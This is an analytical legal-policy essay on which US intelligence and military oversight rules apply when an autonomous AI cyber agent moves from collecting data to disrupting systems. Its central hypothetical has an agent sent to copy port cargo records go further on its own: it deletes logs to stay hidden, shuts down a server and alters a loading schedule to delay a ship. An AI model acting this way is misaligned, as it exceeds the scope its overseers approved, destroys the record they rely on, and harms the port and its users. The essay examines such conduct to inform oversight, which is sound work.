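# Which Oversight Rules Apply When an Autonomous Cyber Agent Shifts from Spying to Attacking

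## Why one intrusion can be both spying and attack

Governments break into foreign computer networks to copy information, to damage or disrupt systems, or only to keep a way in for later. The law treats these purposes separately. An official who can approve copying documents may have no power to approve shutting down a port, and the legislators who hear about one may never hear about the other.

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions in computer networks with little or no human input between them. It can begin a task by copying files and end it by disabling a machine, without anyone deciding that it should. It is then hard to tell which rules apply, partly because the legal categories for spying and attacking overlap and partly because both use nearly the same techniques.

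### The legal categories

Collection means secretly entering a computer system to copy information from it. It is like a clerk photographing a harbour's paper cargo ledger at night and putting it back on the shelf. The harbour works as usual the next morning. An effects operation alters, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. The everyday word for this is "attack", though that word has a narrower meaning in international law.

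US law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its own role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). A government that secretly pays dockers in another country to strike is engaging in covert action, because the strike is visible but the government's role is hidden. A clandestine operation hides the operation itself. Activity whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence falls outside the definition, and so do "traditional military activities", an exception that matters a great deal for cyber operations.

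In a military operation, armed forces act under a commander's orders, as when a patrol boat blocks a harbour mouth. Military operations in networks can also be secret, and they can consist of copying data or damaging systems.

Preparation of the environment means gaining access to a network and placing tools in it so that a later military operation can use them. The harbour equivalent is a soldier who has the gate key copied and keeps the copy, without taking or breaking anything. In an assessment quoted by MeriTalk, US intelligence agencies describe the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon as an effort to preposition access on critical infrastructure for attacks during a crisis or conflict. In *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, Brown (2015) places such preparation somewhere between spying and attack, and suggests that a victim could see it as the equivalent of planting explosives for later use.

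Who is told about an operation, and when, depends on whether it is labeled a covert action or a military operation. A covert action requires a finding, the President's written determination that the action is necessary, and the intelligence committees of Congress must generally be notified before it begins. The armed services committees oversee military operations, and DeVine notes that they generally learn of secret ones after those operations have begun. Officials call the two sets of rules "Title 50" and "Title 10", after the parts of the US Code that contain most of the law on intelligence and the armed forces, respectively.

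One cannot classify an operation by who carries it out. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA whom DeVine cites, described the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a covert action that ran under a military chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the same general or admiral leads both US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and both organizations have their headquarters at the same base in Maryland.

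### The same way in

An intrusion for spying and one for attack can be identical until the payload runs. In the National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* (2009), where "cyberexploitation" means collection, a committee of the US National Research Council explains that both need a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. The committee compares the target to a locked file cabinet. The vulnerability is an easily picked lock, access is a way into the room, and the payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open. A spy copies the papers, while a saboteur destroys or rewrites them.

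In Brown's account, an intruder identifies a target, penetrates it, establishes a lasting presence, exploits that presence for information, and finally causes harm. He says penetration, presence and exploitation may be exactly the same for a spy and an attacker, and only the harm distinguishes them. Stealing secrets harms the victim's relative position, while an attack harms the machine, the data, or the equipment that the machine controls.

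The victim therefore has to guess the intruder's intent from a few clues. One is what the tool can do. In 2008 a foreign intelligence service got malicious software into US military networks. No one reported that the software could damage anything, so Brown thinks the victim would have been unlikely to mistake its purpose. Another clue is the intruder's location. The control systems of a water plant or a power grid hold few secrets, so an intruder there seems to be planning to break something, although he may only be passing through to a connected network. A port is more ambiguous because its network can hold both cargo records worth stealing and the systems that move the cargo.

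The National Academies committee pointed out that one payload can copy data in the early stages of a conflict and later degrade the network on command. Adding the attack function to a collection tool costs so little that procurement managers might sensibly do it routinely. Schneier's *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack* quotes a 2011 EU policy document as saying that an attack requires exploitation first, so preparations for cyberwarfare may begin as espionage or be disguised as it.

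Spying can also change the target system. Intruders who only want to read data may still weaken the antivirus software, alter the operating system, install a backdoor or force a restart. Brown observes that each of these damages the target if damage includes making a system work less well. US doctrine defines such "enabling operations" as part of collection. That may be a sensible rule for ordinary cases, but it means that a change to the target is not enough by itself to distinguish an attack from spying.

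Sometimes even the operator does not know whether an intrusion will turn out to be spying or an attack. Small details of configuration can change the outcome of a cyber operation, and the National Academies committee warned that nobody can reliably predict how effects will cascade from one system to the next. It also found that the indirect effects, on whatever the computer controls or whoever relies on it, nearly always matter more than the direct ones. An operator who switches off a minor server to keep reading files may find out only afterwards what else depended on it. A team may also break in only to spy and realise months later that it could use the same access to attack.

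### What an autonomous cyber agent is

An agent consists of a model, some tools, a goal, and a loop that connects them. The operators write down the goal and any limits they think of. The model, today usually a large language model, receives the goal and a description of the situation and outputs a proposed next action. Surrounding software carries out that action through a tool, such as a program that searches files. The result goes back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or somebody stops it. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier steps. Some create sub-agents to handle parts of the job without continuous human intervention, according to TechInformed's report on 2026 guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries.

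Operators deliberately leave the intermediate steps to the agent. If they could list every step in advance, they would write an ordinary script, but they do not know what the inside of the network looks like, so they rely on the model to work out how to reach the goal in the conditions it finds. Many of the steps it chooses are predictable in kind, if not in detail. An agent that has to copy records for several days must keep its connection and avoid discovery, whatever the records are about. Its plan may therefore include steps to avoid discovery even if the instructions never mention it, and the most effective of these may be to change something on the target.

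An agent "chooses" such a step only in the sense that the model outputs that action and not another. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* warns of agents that drift from their objectives because of design flaws or because an adversary subverts them. Those dangers are real, but an agent can also go beyond what its operators had in mind without malfunctioning, while pursuing exactly the goal they gave it.

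Agents also weaken the distinction that the National Academies committee relied on. An engineer can inspect a conventional tool's payload before launch and see whether it can delete anything. An agent has no fixed payload. If it has administrator rights on a machine, it can copy a file or erase it, and an inspection before launch will show only that it can do both.

A human team faces the same uncertainty about effects, but it would normally stop before changing its purpose. *JP 3-12*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for cyberspace operations, stresses that commanders and their staff must clearly understand which actions the current order authorises (this is the 2018 wording; a newer edition dates from December 2022). Operations in foreign networks need their own mission authority. So an operator who has orders to copy shipping records and notices that she could also delay a ship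 has to ask a commander or a lawyer. That conversation takes time, and it means that a particular person approved or refused the change. People remained involved even in the largely automated spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They reportedly still selected the targets and approved the removal of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026).

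*JP 3-12* classifies a mission solely by the intent of the authority that orders it, and the actions within the mission solely by the effects they create. This assumes that intent and effects will match. With a human team they usually do, because someone has to intend disruption before the team disrupts anything. But an agent can carry out an attack on the network while the commander's intent remains collection throughout. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rules of engagement, operational authorities and oversight requirements all developed on the assumption of human agency.

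### The port example

In a hypothetical case, a government wants to know which arms shipments pass through a foreign port. A responsible official authorises an operation, and the operators tell an autonomous agent to track the shipments by copying records from the port's network. The approved scope consists of the authorised targets, actions, effects and duration. Here, the only approved action is copying. Different rules apply depending on whether an intelligence service or a military command launches the operation, even though the events on the network are the same.

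| Hour | What the agent does | What happens at the port |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts copying cargo records, as instructed | Work continues as usual |
| 30 | Deletes log entries in order to stay hidden | The port loses part of its own record of the intrusion |
| 52 | Shuts down a monitoring server | Cargo handling unexpectedly halts for six hours |
| 70 | Alters a loading schedule | One shipment leaves two days late |

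No person ordered or approved the steps at hours 30, 52 and 70. At some point during the intrusion, the agent's activity shifts from collection to producing effects, but exactly when is open to argument.

The deletion at hour 30 changes data on the target, but spies do this routinely. The NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint advisory with other US agencies and allied services, describes a Russian military intelligence campaign that closely resembles the first part of the example. The Russian unit targeted ports and transport firms, looked for accounts with access to shipping manifests and cargo details, and deleted event logs. The advisory still calls the campaign espionage.

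The effect at hour 52 is far larger, and nobody foresaw it. Ports do depend this heavily on their computers. Claims Journal's *U.S. Warns Allies Russia Seeking to Disrupt Cargo Shipping Firms* (2024) reports that ransomware, which locks up files or systems until the victim pays, hit Japan's biggest port in 2023, shut down a container terminal and delayed shipments. Those hackers meant to cause disruption, so the case shows that a computer failure can stop cargo but not how often a spy would stop it by accident.

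At hour 70 the agent causes the delay on purpose. A plan for tracking shipments could lead to this step because cargo drops out of the port's records once the ship sails, so keeping the ship at the quay for two more days allows two more days of tracking. The step may serve the original goal, but it also interferes with another country's trade, which the official who signed the approval never considered. The port's staff would notice the six-hour stoppage at once, but they might not notice an altered schedule, since it looks like any other.

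An overseer who examines the operation afterwards, whether an inspector general or a member of a legislative committee, has three questions to put:

- Who approved this? Someone approved the copying of records. The overseer needs to know whether that approval stretches to the logs, the server and the schedule, and if it does not, who could have given one that did.
- Who had to be told? The answer depends on whether the operation counted as collection, covert action or military activity at each stage, and on whether notice was due before the event or after it.
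- What record shows it? The agent erased some of the port's logs at hour 30, so the evidence has to come largely from whatever the operators' own systems kept.

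## The rules when the operation starts as intelligence work

### Permission to collect

If an intelligence agency launches the port operation, its lawyer first checks that the agency may collect the cargo records. That authority comes mainly from *Executive Order 12333* (1981, revised in 2008), a presidential order that assigns each US intelligence agency its tasks. The CIA and the NSA may both secretly collect foreign intelligence. The NSA collects signals intelligence, which comes from communications and other electronic signals, and no other department may do that work unless the Secretary of Defense delegates it.

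Agency heads decide in their own procedures which official must approve a particular intrusion, because the order does not specify one. The National Security Council (NSC), the President's committee of senior officials, also reviews proposals for "sensitive intelligence operations", even when they involve only collection. Breaking into an ally's port could well count as one.

The strictest rules protect "United States persons", which the order defines to include most companies incorporated in the United States. These rules could matter at the port because cargo records are full of company names. The agency may collect, keep or pass on information about such companies only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. If a technique would require a warrant in police work, the agency may use it against a US person abroad only after the Attorney General also finds probable cause to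 believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Suppose the port's files contain a password and the cyber agent uses it to enter the network of an American shipping line. The cyber agent is still only copying records, but it has left its approved scope, and the new target probably requires an approval that nobody sought.

### What the intelligence committees must hear

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (section 3091 of Title 50) make the President responsible for keeping the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The section expressly does not require the committees' approval before an activity begins.

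Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (section 3092), the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved have the same duty to the committees. They must also report significant failures and, on request, give the committees information about an activity, including its legal basis. A report on a significant activity or failure must explain in writing the facts and why they matter.

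Section 3092 does not define "significant". DeVine explains that a 2017 directive on notifying Congress leaves the decision to the agency concerned. The directive's examples include activities with a foreseeable and significant risk of exposure and loss of life, activities likely to have a major impact on foreign policy, and new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. An ordinary theft of shipping records might fit none of these examples. The first use of an agent that picks its own steps arguably counts as a new technique, though later uses may not.

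The agency then generally has 14 days to notify the committees, counted from its final determination that the activity is reportable, not necessarily from when the activity begins. A 70-hour operation could be over before the notice is due, even though the statute covers anticipated activities.

Officials may also limit who hears about especially sensitive collection. Their duty to inform both committees is qualified by the need to protect sources and methods, and by custom the executive branch sometimes briefs only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. DeVine notes that no statute provides for this "Gang of Four", but the committees have reportedly accepted it.

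None of these duties mentions AI. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how their AI systems perform, including whether they perform lawfully, but that provision does not require them to send Congress the results. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate bill would go further by requiring the Director to report any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it.

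### When secret work becomes covert action

Only covert action needs a finding, so the lawyer next tests the plan against the definition in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093). The definition has four elements:

- There must be an activity of the US government. Software that an agency runs for its own ends meets this description, whoever or whatever picks the individual steps.
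- The activity must be one "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad". The section sets no minimum size, so a delay to a single arms shipment could qualify.
- The government must intend that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".
- The activity must fall outside a list of exceptions. The list includes intelligence collection, traditional military activities, and routine support to other agencies' open work abroad.

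Any secret intrusion meets the concealment test for covert action, because spies also hide their sponsor. Whether an intrusion counts as covert action therefore depends almost entirely on its purpose. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* observes that activities in cyberspace can be indistinguishable from covert actions, but that this does not make all of them covert actions.

The log deletion at hour 30 hardly influences conditions in the foreign country, and it might also come under an exception for "traditional activities to improve or maintain the operational security" of government programs. The six-hour stoppage at hour 52 did affect the port's business, but nobody intended it to. The definition covers activity "to influence" conditions, so an unforeseen accident is probably not covert action, however large. Oddly, this means the President's approval is least likely to be necessary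 for the most unexpected effects. The operation is still an intelligence activity, though, so the duty to keep the committees informed still applies.

The altered loading schedule at hour 70 is harder to classify, because the agent's plan did depend on delaying the ship.

### Whose purpose counts

Section 3093 exempts "activities the primary purpose of which is to acquire intelligence". West recounts in *The Rise of the “Fifth Fight” in Cyberspace* that an NSC directive of the 1950s already separated espionage from covert operations. But the exception leaves unclear whose purpose decides, and whether to judge an operation as a whole or step by step. This matters at hour 70, when the official wanted only information and the agent held up a ship to get it.

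The agency's lawyer could argue that only people have purposes in law, and that all the people involved wanted information. The word "primary" implies that collection may also have other aims and effects. A human spy might bribe a harbour clerk to hold a ship overnight so that he can photograph the cargo. He delays the ship, but his purpose is to get the photographs. On this view, the altered schedule was a means of collecting information and required no finding. This reading is also practical, since officials know their own purpose at launch and can classify the operation then.

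An overseer could reply that the exception covers "activities", and that the section elsewhere refers to "any aspect" of a covert action, so Congress expected people to examine its parts. Altering a schedule yields no information by itself. It works by changing what the port does, which looks very much like influencing conditions abroad. If the goal at launch covered every later step, an agency could shut a port for a week to keep access to the port's files and still call the operation collection. Worse, an agency that wanted disruption could record a collection goal and let the agent find a disruptive way to reach it.

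The official's purpose seems a better test than the agent's, because the statute regulates government decisions and the agent holds no office. However, the goal written in the approval is only one piece of evidence about that purpose. If trials had shown that the agent often interferes with its targets, an official who launched it anyway accepted the interference. If operators watch the agent alter the schedule and let it continue, the delay from then on is also their choice. As the disruption grows, it becomes harder to call information the primary purpose. The model's explanation of a step may help show what the step was for, but it cannot establish what an official who never read it intended.

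### The finding

If the agency plans a covert action, the NSC first sends the President a recommendation that includes any dissents, and it periodically reviews the operation afterwards. Under Executive Order 12333, the CIA carries out covert action unless the President determines that another agency is more likely to achieve the objective. The armed forces may also do so in a declared war or in hostilities that the President has reported to Congress. So if the NSA launched the port operation and the altered schedule was covert action, the operation lacked a finding and the wrong agency carried it out.

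In the finding, the President must determine that the action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The President must also name every agency that will take a significant part and state whether any outside party, such as a foreign service, will do so. The finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. Under section 3094, no agency may spend money on a covert action until the President has issued the finding.

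If the government must act at once and there is no time to write a finding, someone must record the President's decision in writing as the President makes it. Officials must then turn that record into a finding as soon as possible, and "in no event more than 48 hours after the decision is made". The 48 hours apply only to writing the finding, and the President must still decide before the action starts.

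### Notice of a covert action

Section 3093 provides three ways of telling Congress about a finding:

| Situation | Who receives the finding | When | What the President must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covert action | Both intelligence committees | As soon as possible after approval, and before the action begins | A signed copy for each committee's chair |
| Extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests | The "Gang of Eight" | Before the action begins | Written reasons for limiting access, and a general description for the other committee members |
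| No advance notice at all | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | Reasons for not giving notice beforehand |

The Gang of Eight consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees and the party leaders in the House and the Senate. The President may add other congressional leaders. Within 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all members of the committees or explain in writing why access has to stay limited. The statute does not define "timely" as a specific number of days.

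The duty continues after the first notice. The President must notify Congress in writing, in the same manner, of any significant change in an approved covert action and of any "significant undertaking pursuant to a previously approved finding". To judge whether an undertaking is significant, the President considers, among other things, whether it:

- puts lives at significant risk;
- requires wider authorities;
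- costs a significant amount;
- could expose intelligence sources or methods; or
- could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it became public.

An informal version of this rule predates the present statute. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA's director agreed in 1986 that the committee would receive advance notice when an ongoing operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time, even if that step required no further approval from above. They reportedly reached the agreement some months after President Reagan signed a finding for secret missile transfers to Iran.

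A rule of this kind depends on somebody recognising a significant undertaking before it happens. Officers arranging a missile shipment have weeks to do so, but an autonomous agent can move from one kind of interference to another in seconds, and its operators may learn of the undertaking only from its logs.

### When the agent acts before the President decides

A finding cannot approve "a covert action, or any aspect of any such action, which already has occurred". The only exception, the emergency route, helps less than it may seem to.

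Assume that altering the loading schedule was covert action, and that the operators see at hour 68 what the agent is about to do. They pause it and reach the President, who approves the step at hour 69 while an aide writes down the decision. The agent alters the schedule at hour 70. The approval is valid as long as the written finding exists by hour 117, and the President can explain to the committees afterwards why they had no advance notice.

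Suppose the agent alters the schedule at hour 70, the operators notice at hour 75, and the President signs a finding at hour 76. That finding can authorise the agency to leave the false schedule in place and keep the ship waiting from then on, but not the alteration itself or the six hours that followed. Signing faster would not change this, because the 48 hours run from a presidential decision and the President had made none when the agent acted.

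The rule works partly by deterring human officers, who have a strong reason to ask first if they know that no later approval can protect them. A model has no career or liberty to lose, so the rule can deter only the people who launch and supervise it, and they may not be able to predict what it will do. Just Security cites recent hacking incidents as evidence of the danger from misalignment, in which an agent pursues goals its operators did not intend.

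The rule also gives the agency a reason to avoid the covert action label. If the altered schedule was covert action, the missing approval cannot be remedied, but if it was collection, or an accident during collection, that approval was never required. An agency that discovers the change at hour 75 will therefore be inclined to stress the official's original purpose, and an overseer should expect an argument about the primary purpose exception at that point.

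### Whether a broad finding could cover the agent's choices

Since approval cannot come afterwards, an agency might seek broad approval beforehand. The issue is practical because the US cyber strategy, as quoted by Just Security, pledges to use agentic AI for network "defense and disruption".

Broad findings are not new. World Politics Review's *Don't Rush to Judge the CIA's Covert Cyber Offensive* explains that the White House often frames them around a general objective, such as keeping Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons, and then approves specific operations one by one. In 2018 President Trump reportedly signed a finding that let the CIA approve its own cyber operations without going back to the White House, as Yahoo News revealed two years later. The Yahoo passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020) describes the finding as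 centered on a capability, covert action in cyberspace, instead of a particular foreign policy goal. Former officials said the agency had since carried out disruptive operations against Iran and Russia, according to Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020), whose writer was also the Yahoo story's lead author. The finding's text remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it limits targets and effects.

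The best argument for covering an agent's choices in this way comes from the statute. Section 3093 requires a finding to rest on an objective and to name the participants, but it does not require a list of steps, and no President approves each command an officer types. The duty to report significant undertakings under an earlier finding would also make little sense if a finding covered only what the President knew about when signing it. And if the President may let CIA officers choose operations, it is hard to see why those officers may not let a tool they have selected and limited choose the steps. For example, a finding that authorises the CIA to delay arms shipments through a named port by any reversible means would cover the altered schedule whether a person or a model chose it.

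The best counterargument also starts from the text. The President must determine that "such an action" is necessary, and nobody can determine that about an action no one has thought of. The section requires a written plan for responding to public exposure "for each type of activity undertaken as part of a covert action", so someone must at least know the types. When the White House delegates to CIA officers, a person still reads the finding and decides that a step falls within it. If the agent takes the step without that check, no person compares it with the finding until afterward. Officials could then wait to see what the agent did and declare that a sufficiently vague finding had covered it all along, which would in practice get around the bar on retroactive approval.

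The two arguments differ less than they seem to. If a finding names the kinds of target and the kinds of effect, the President has considered them, and an agent that chooses among them is in much the same position as an officer in the field. The agency would still have to notify Congress of any significant undertaking. But if a finding authorises whatever effects the agent considers useful, the President has determined very little, and an overseer would have good grounds to say it covers nothing in particular.

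None of this would help the port operation, which had no finding. An existing finding for the CIA's cyber operations would not cover an agent run by the NSA unless the finding named the NSA as a participant. An agency also could not sensibly obtain a finding for every collection task as a precaution, because the President would have to determine that a covert action was necessary when the agency was asking only for information.

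## The rules when the operation is military

If a military command rather than an intelligence agency runs the port operation, the commander's lawyer works mainly from Title 10 and will rarely have to ask the President for a finding.

### How secret military operations avoid the covert action rules

Section 3093 excludes "traditional military activities" from covert action but does not define them. Congress's explanatory report on the 1991 law behind that section tied the phrase to operations that were under a military commander, were part of hostilities that were under way or for which officials had approved planning, and were ones in which the United States did not mean to hide its overall role. A secret intrusion into the port of a country at peace with the United States does not fit that description well, so lawyers could argue about whether the military needed a finding for one.

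Congress ended most of that argument in 2018, when it expanded section 394 of Title 10, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. A "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" now counts as a traditional military activity. It has to meet four conditions:

- It is a military activity or operation in cyberspace, or a preparatory action associated with one.
- The President or the Secretary of Defense (whom the current administration calls the Secretary of War) has authorised it.
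- The military conducts it in secret, intending that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".
- It serves one of three purposes. It may form part of a military operation plan that the President or the Secretary approved "in anticipation of hostilities or as directed by" either of them. It may deter or defend against attacks or malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States or at the Defense Department's networks and other assets. Or it may support "information related capabilities", broadly the military's tools for affecting information and the people who rely on it.

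The secrecy condition is surprising because the same intention is part of what makes an activity covert action. A qualifying operation needs no finding, does not have to be reported to the intelligence committees as a covert action before it starts, and is not subject to the ban on approving covert action retroactively. Section 394 also affirms that the military may conduct such operations "short of hostilities" and in places where no hostilities are occurring, so peace with the port's government does not rule one out.

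How much the list of purposes restricts operations depends on the meaning of "or as directed by". On a broad reading, any operation the Secretary directs qualifies. On a narrower one, the operation must still be part of an approved plan, and the Secretary's direction replaces only the requirement that hostilities be anticipated. The narrower reading seems better, since the Secretary or the President has to authorise every qualifying operation anyway, so the broad reading would make the other two purposes almost redundant. But the department has an obvious reason to prefer the broad reading, and a court is unlikely to rule on the question.

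Because of the authorisation condition, the exemption is least secure for steps that an autonomous agent takes without anyone's approval. In the port example, the Secretary authorised copying, but nobody authorised the change to the loading schedule at hour 70. If lawyers test the operation as a whole, it was authorised. If they test each activity, the change falls outside section 394, and they must either defend it under the older, undefined exception or argue that no official meant to influence anything.

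### Preparing for an attack and collecting intelligence

Section 394 expressly mentions preparation of the environment as something the military may do. Imagine two agents in the port's network. Each maps the network, steals an administrator's password and leaves a backdoor, and the port's security staff would find the same backdoor in the same folder whichever agent left it. The NSA runs one agent so that it can read next month's cargo records, and Cyber Command runs the other so that a commander could stop the cranes if a war began.

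If an NSA intrusion is significant enough, the intelligence committees must be told about it. A Cyber Command intrusion instead goes into a quarterly briefing for the "congressional defense committees", which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. Legislators in one group may never learn what those in the other know, even though one officer is in charge of both intrusions. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that leading both organisations lets him make and carry out decisions faster. He also listed collection and exploitation among the tasks for which Cyber Command uses AI, so a military agent may well do work that an intelligence agency would call spying.

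Officials draw the line between spying and attacking in different places. Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, told the House Armed Services Committee that China's placing of disruptive tools in American infrastructure goes well beyond traditional espionage. In August 2026 President Trump set up a programme in which vetted companies may hack foreign criminal groups, supervised by the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The memorandum that created it, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), defines a surveillance operation to include gathering information "that can be used for future Cyber Effects Operations". The programme is not military, but much of what a commander would call preparation counts as surveillance under its definition.

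Activity on the network doesn't show whether an operation is military preparation or intelligence collection, so an overseer has to look at what the access was for. A link to a particular military plan points to preparation, as does a backdoor on a crane controller. If the copied records went to analysts and no plan mentions the port, the operation looks like intelligence collection under a military label. Some operations are both. Telling the defense committees does not cancel the duty to inform the intelligence committees, because two of the military notice laws, sections 395 and 396, expressly leave the requirements of the National Security Act unchanged, and that act contains the duty.

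### Who approves a military operation

Section 394 lets the military act "when appropriately authorized", and presidents have set out the approval process in classified directives. President Obama's 2012 directive required agencies to get approval from various other parts of the government before a cyber attack, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a survey by the privacy organisation EPIC. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which the Federation of American Scientists lists under the title "United States Cyber Operations Policy".

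The government has never published NSPM-13, so outsiders know it only from descriptions. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace". The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the administration delegated additional authorities to the Secretary in 2018 for certain cyber operations. According to sources cited in CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*, the military could then approve some operations without going to the White House.

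Supporters value the speed. Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Angus King, who chaired a congressional commission on cyber policy, urged President Biden in 2022 to keep the memorandum. In a letter that WisPolitics published, they wrote that the memorandum had created an "agile workflow" for offensive operations and that changing it would harm national security. Critics whom EPIC cites feared reckless use of cyberweapons, conflict with foreign governments and damage to other agencies' work. At the port, for example, a military operation that shuts down a server could also cut off the CIA's access to it.

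The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, and CyberScoop later reported an agreement to give the State Department more ability to monitor the military's cyber operations. One difficulty was servers in third countries. If Russian hackers use a server in a country with no part in the dispute, somebody has to decide whether to tell that country before US forces disable the server. An agent that follows connections between machines could run into the same problem without any diplomat knowing.

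Congress also had trouble learning the rules, and MeriTalk reported that more than a year passed before legislators saw NSPM-13. Representative Jim Langevin, who had worried about its effect on stability, said after reading it that he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. His reaction is mild evidence that the delegation has real limits, but nothing public shows what they are or whether a commander may let software choose the effects. If "well-defined" means that each delegation specifies targets and effects, an agent that produces some other effect has acted outside it, but the agent has much more room to act if a delegation names only an adversary and an aim.

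It is also unclear whether NSPM-13 still applies in its 2018 form. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said the White House planned to re-examine the memorandum while carrying out its new cyber strategy, but cautioned that some of the plans could change. Rudd has since said that the published strategy "affords additional operational latitude", which does not show whether the approval rules changed. The public text of the August 2026 memorandum on cybercrime does not mention NSPM-13, but the memorandum also has a classified annex. In September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a Pentagon strategy emphasizing offensive operations and AI was expected soon.

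No replacement for NSPM-13 appears to be public as of early December 2026. EPIC explains that presidential directives stay in force across administrations unless they specify otherwise or a later directive supersedes them. The best working assumption is therefore that NSPM-13 still applies, together with NSPM-21, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as amending it. A classified replacement could exist, so a lawyer with the necessary clearance should check. Trump's second-term memoranda started again from 1, so a newer "NSPM-13" could be about a different subject.

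### The 48-hour notice

The main duty to tell Congress about particular military cyber operations is in section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing "promptly" and no later than 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation" under Title 10. An operation is sensitive only if all of these statements are true:

- It is an offensive or defensive cyber operation.
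- The US armed forces carry it out.
- It "is intended to achieve a cyber effect" against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including that country's armed forces and its proxy forces elsewhere.
- US forces are not involved in hostilities with the target, or the United States has not publicly acknowledged that they are.
- It crosses at least one of five risk thresholds, or the Secretary determines that the matter is an appropriate one for notice.

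Each of the thresholds requires a rating of "medium or high":

| Threshold | What officials have to judge | When they can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral effects estimate | Expected effects beyond the intended ones | Before launch |
| Intelligence gain or loss | What the operation may reveal, or what sources and access it may cost | Before launch |
| Probability of political retaliation | The chance of a hostile response, according to the political-military assessment in the operation's written concept | Before launch |
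| Probability of detection | The chance that somebody discovers an operation that should stay hidden | Before launch |
| Resulting collateral effects | The unintended effects that the operation has | Once they occur |

Two kinds of operation are exempt: training exercises conducted with the consent of every country where the intended effects will occur, and covert action, which has its own reporting rules.

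The requirement about hostilities excludes many wartime operations from the definition. Sutton referred in April 2026 to continuing US military operations against Iran. Disrupting an Iranian port as part of that openly acknowledged fighting would presumably not have required notice under section 395, but disrupting a port in a country at peace with the United States might require it. The definition also excludes operations against ordinary criminal gangs, which are neither countries nor terrorist organisations.

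Section 395 has a separate rule for leaks. If someone discloses a sensitive operation without authorisation, the Secretary must ensure, as far as practicable, that the committees are notified of it immediately. The first notice may be oral, but a signed written notice must follow within 48 hours.

### When the effect was not part of the plan

The stoppage at hour 52 probably would not trigger notice under section 395, even though it was a serious side effect. The commander ordered the agent to copy records, and copying is not normally a cyber effect. Because nobody intended a cyber effect, the operation falls outside the section's definition regardless of its risk. The Secretary's discretion does not change this, because the definition allows it to replace a risk threshold but not the intended effect. The Secretary could still tell the committees.

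The Secretary might instead authorise the agent to slow down a government customs database at the port for an hour, with the planners rating every risk as low. This operation has an intended effect against a country. If the agent then shuts down the same monitoring server, with the same result, the four pre-launch ratings remain low, and section 395 does not require anyone to revise an estimate that events have made out of date. But the fifth threshold covers an operation that officials determine to "result in medium or high collateral effects", and six hours without cargo handling could well count.

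This threshold makes more sense if it applies to what actually happened, because as a forecast it would only repeat the collateral effects estimate. A government lawyer might object that it is a forecast, since the words "is determined to" introduce all five thresholds. Even if it applies to actual effects, the outcome is strange, because the defense committees should hear within two days about a stoppage that grew out of a small planned disruption, but perhaps not about an identical stoppage during an operation that was supposed to disrupt nothing.

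At hour 70 the agent delayed a ship on purpose. If the test here is what officials intend, as it should be for covert action, the operation has an intended effect only once a commander knows of the altered schedule and leaves it in place. Someone might also argue that the effect is not "against" a country if a private company runs the port, but that argument is weaker if the delayed cargo belongs to the country's army.

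Even when an operation meets the definition, someone has to notice that it does. Section 395 does not specify who determines that collateral effects were medium or high, or how soon they must do so. The agent's logs might record only that a server stopped responding, while people at the port can see that the cranes have stopped but nobody at Cyber Command can.

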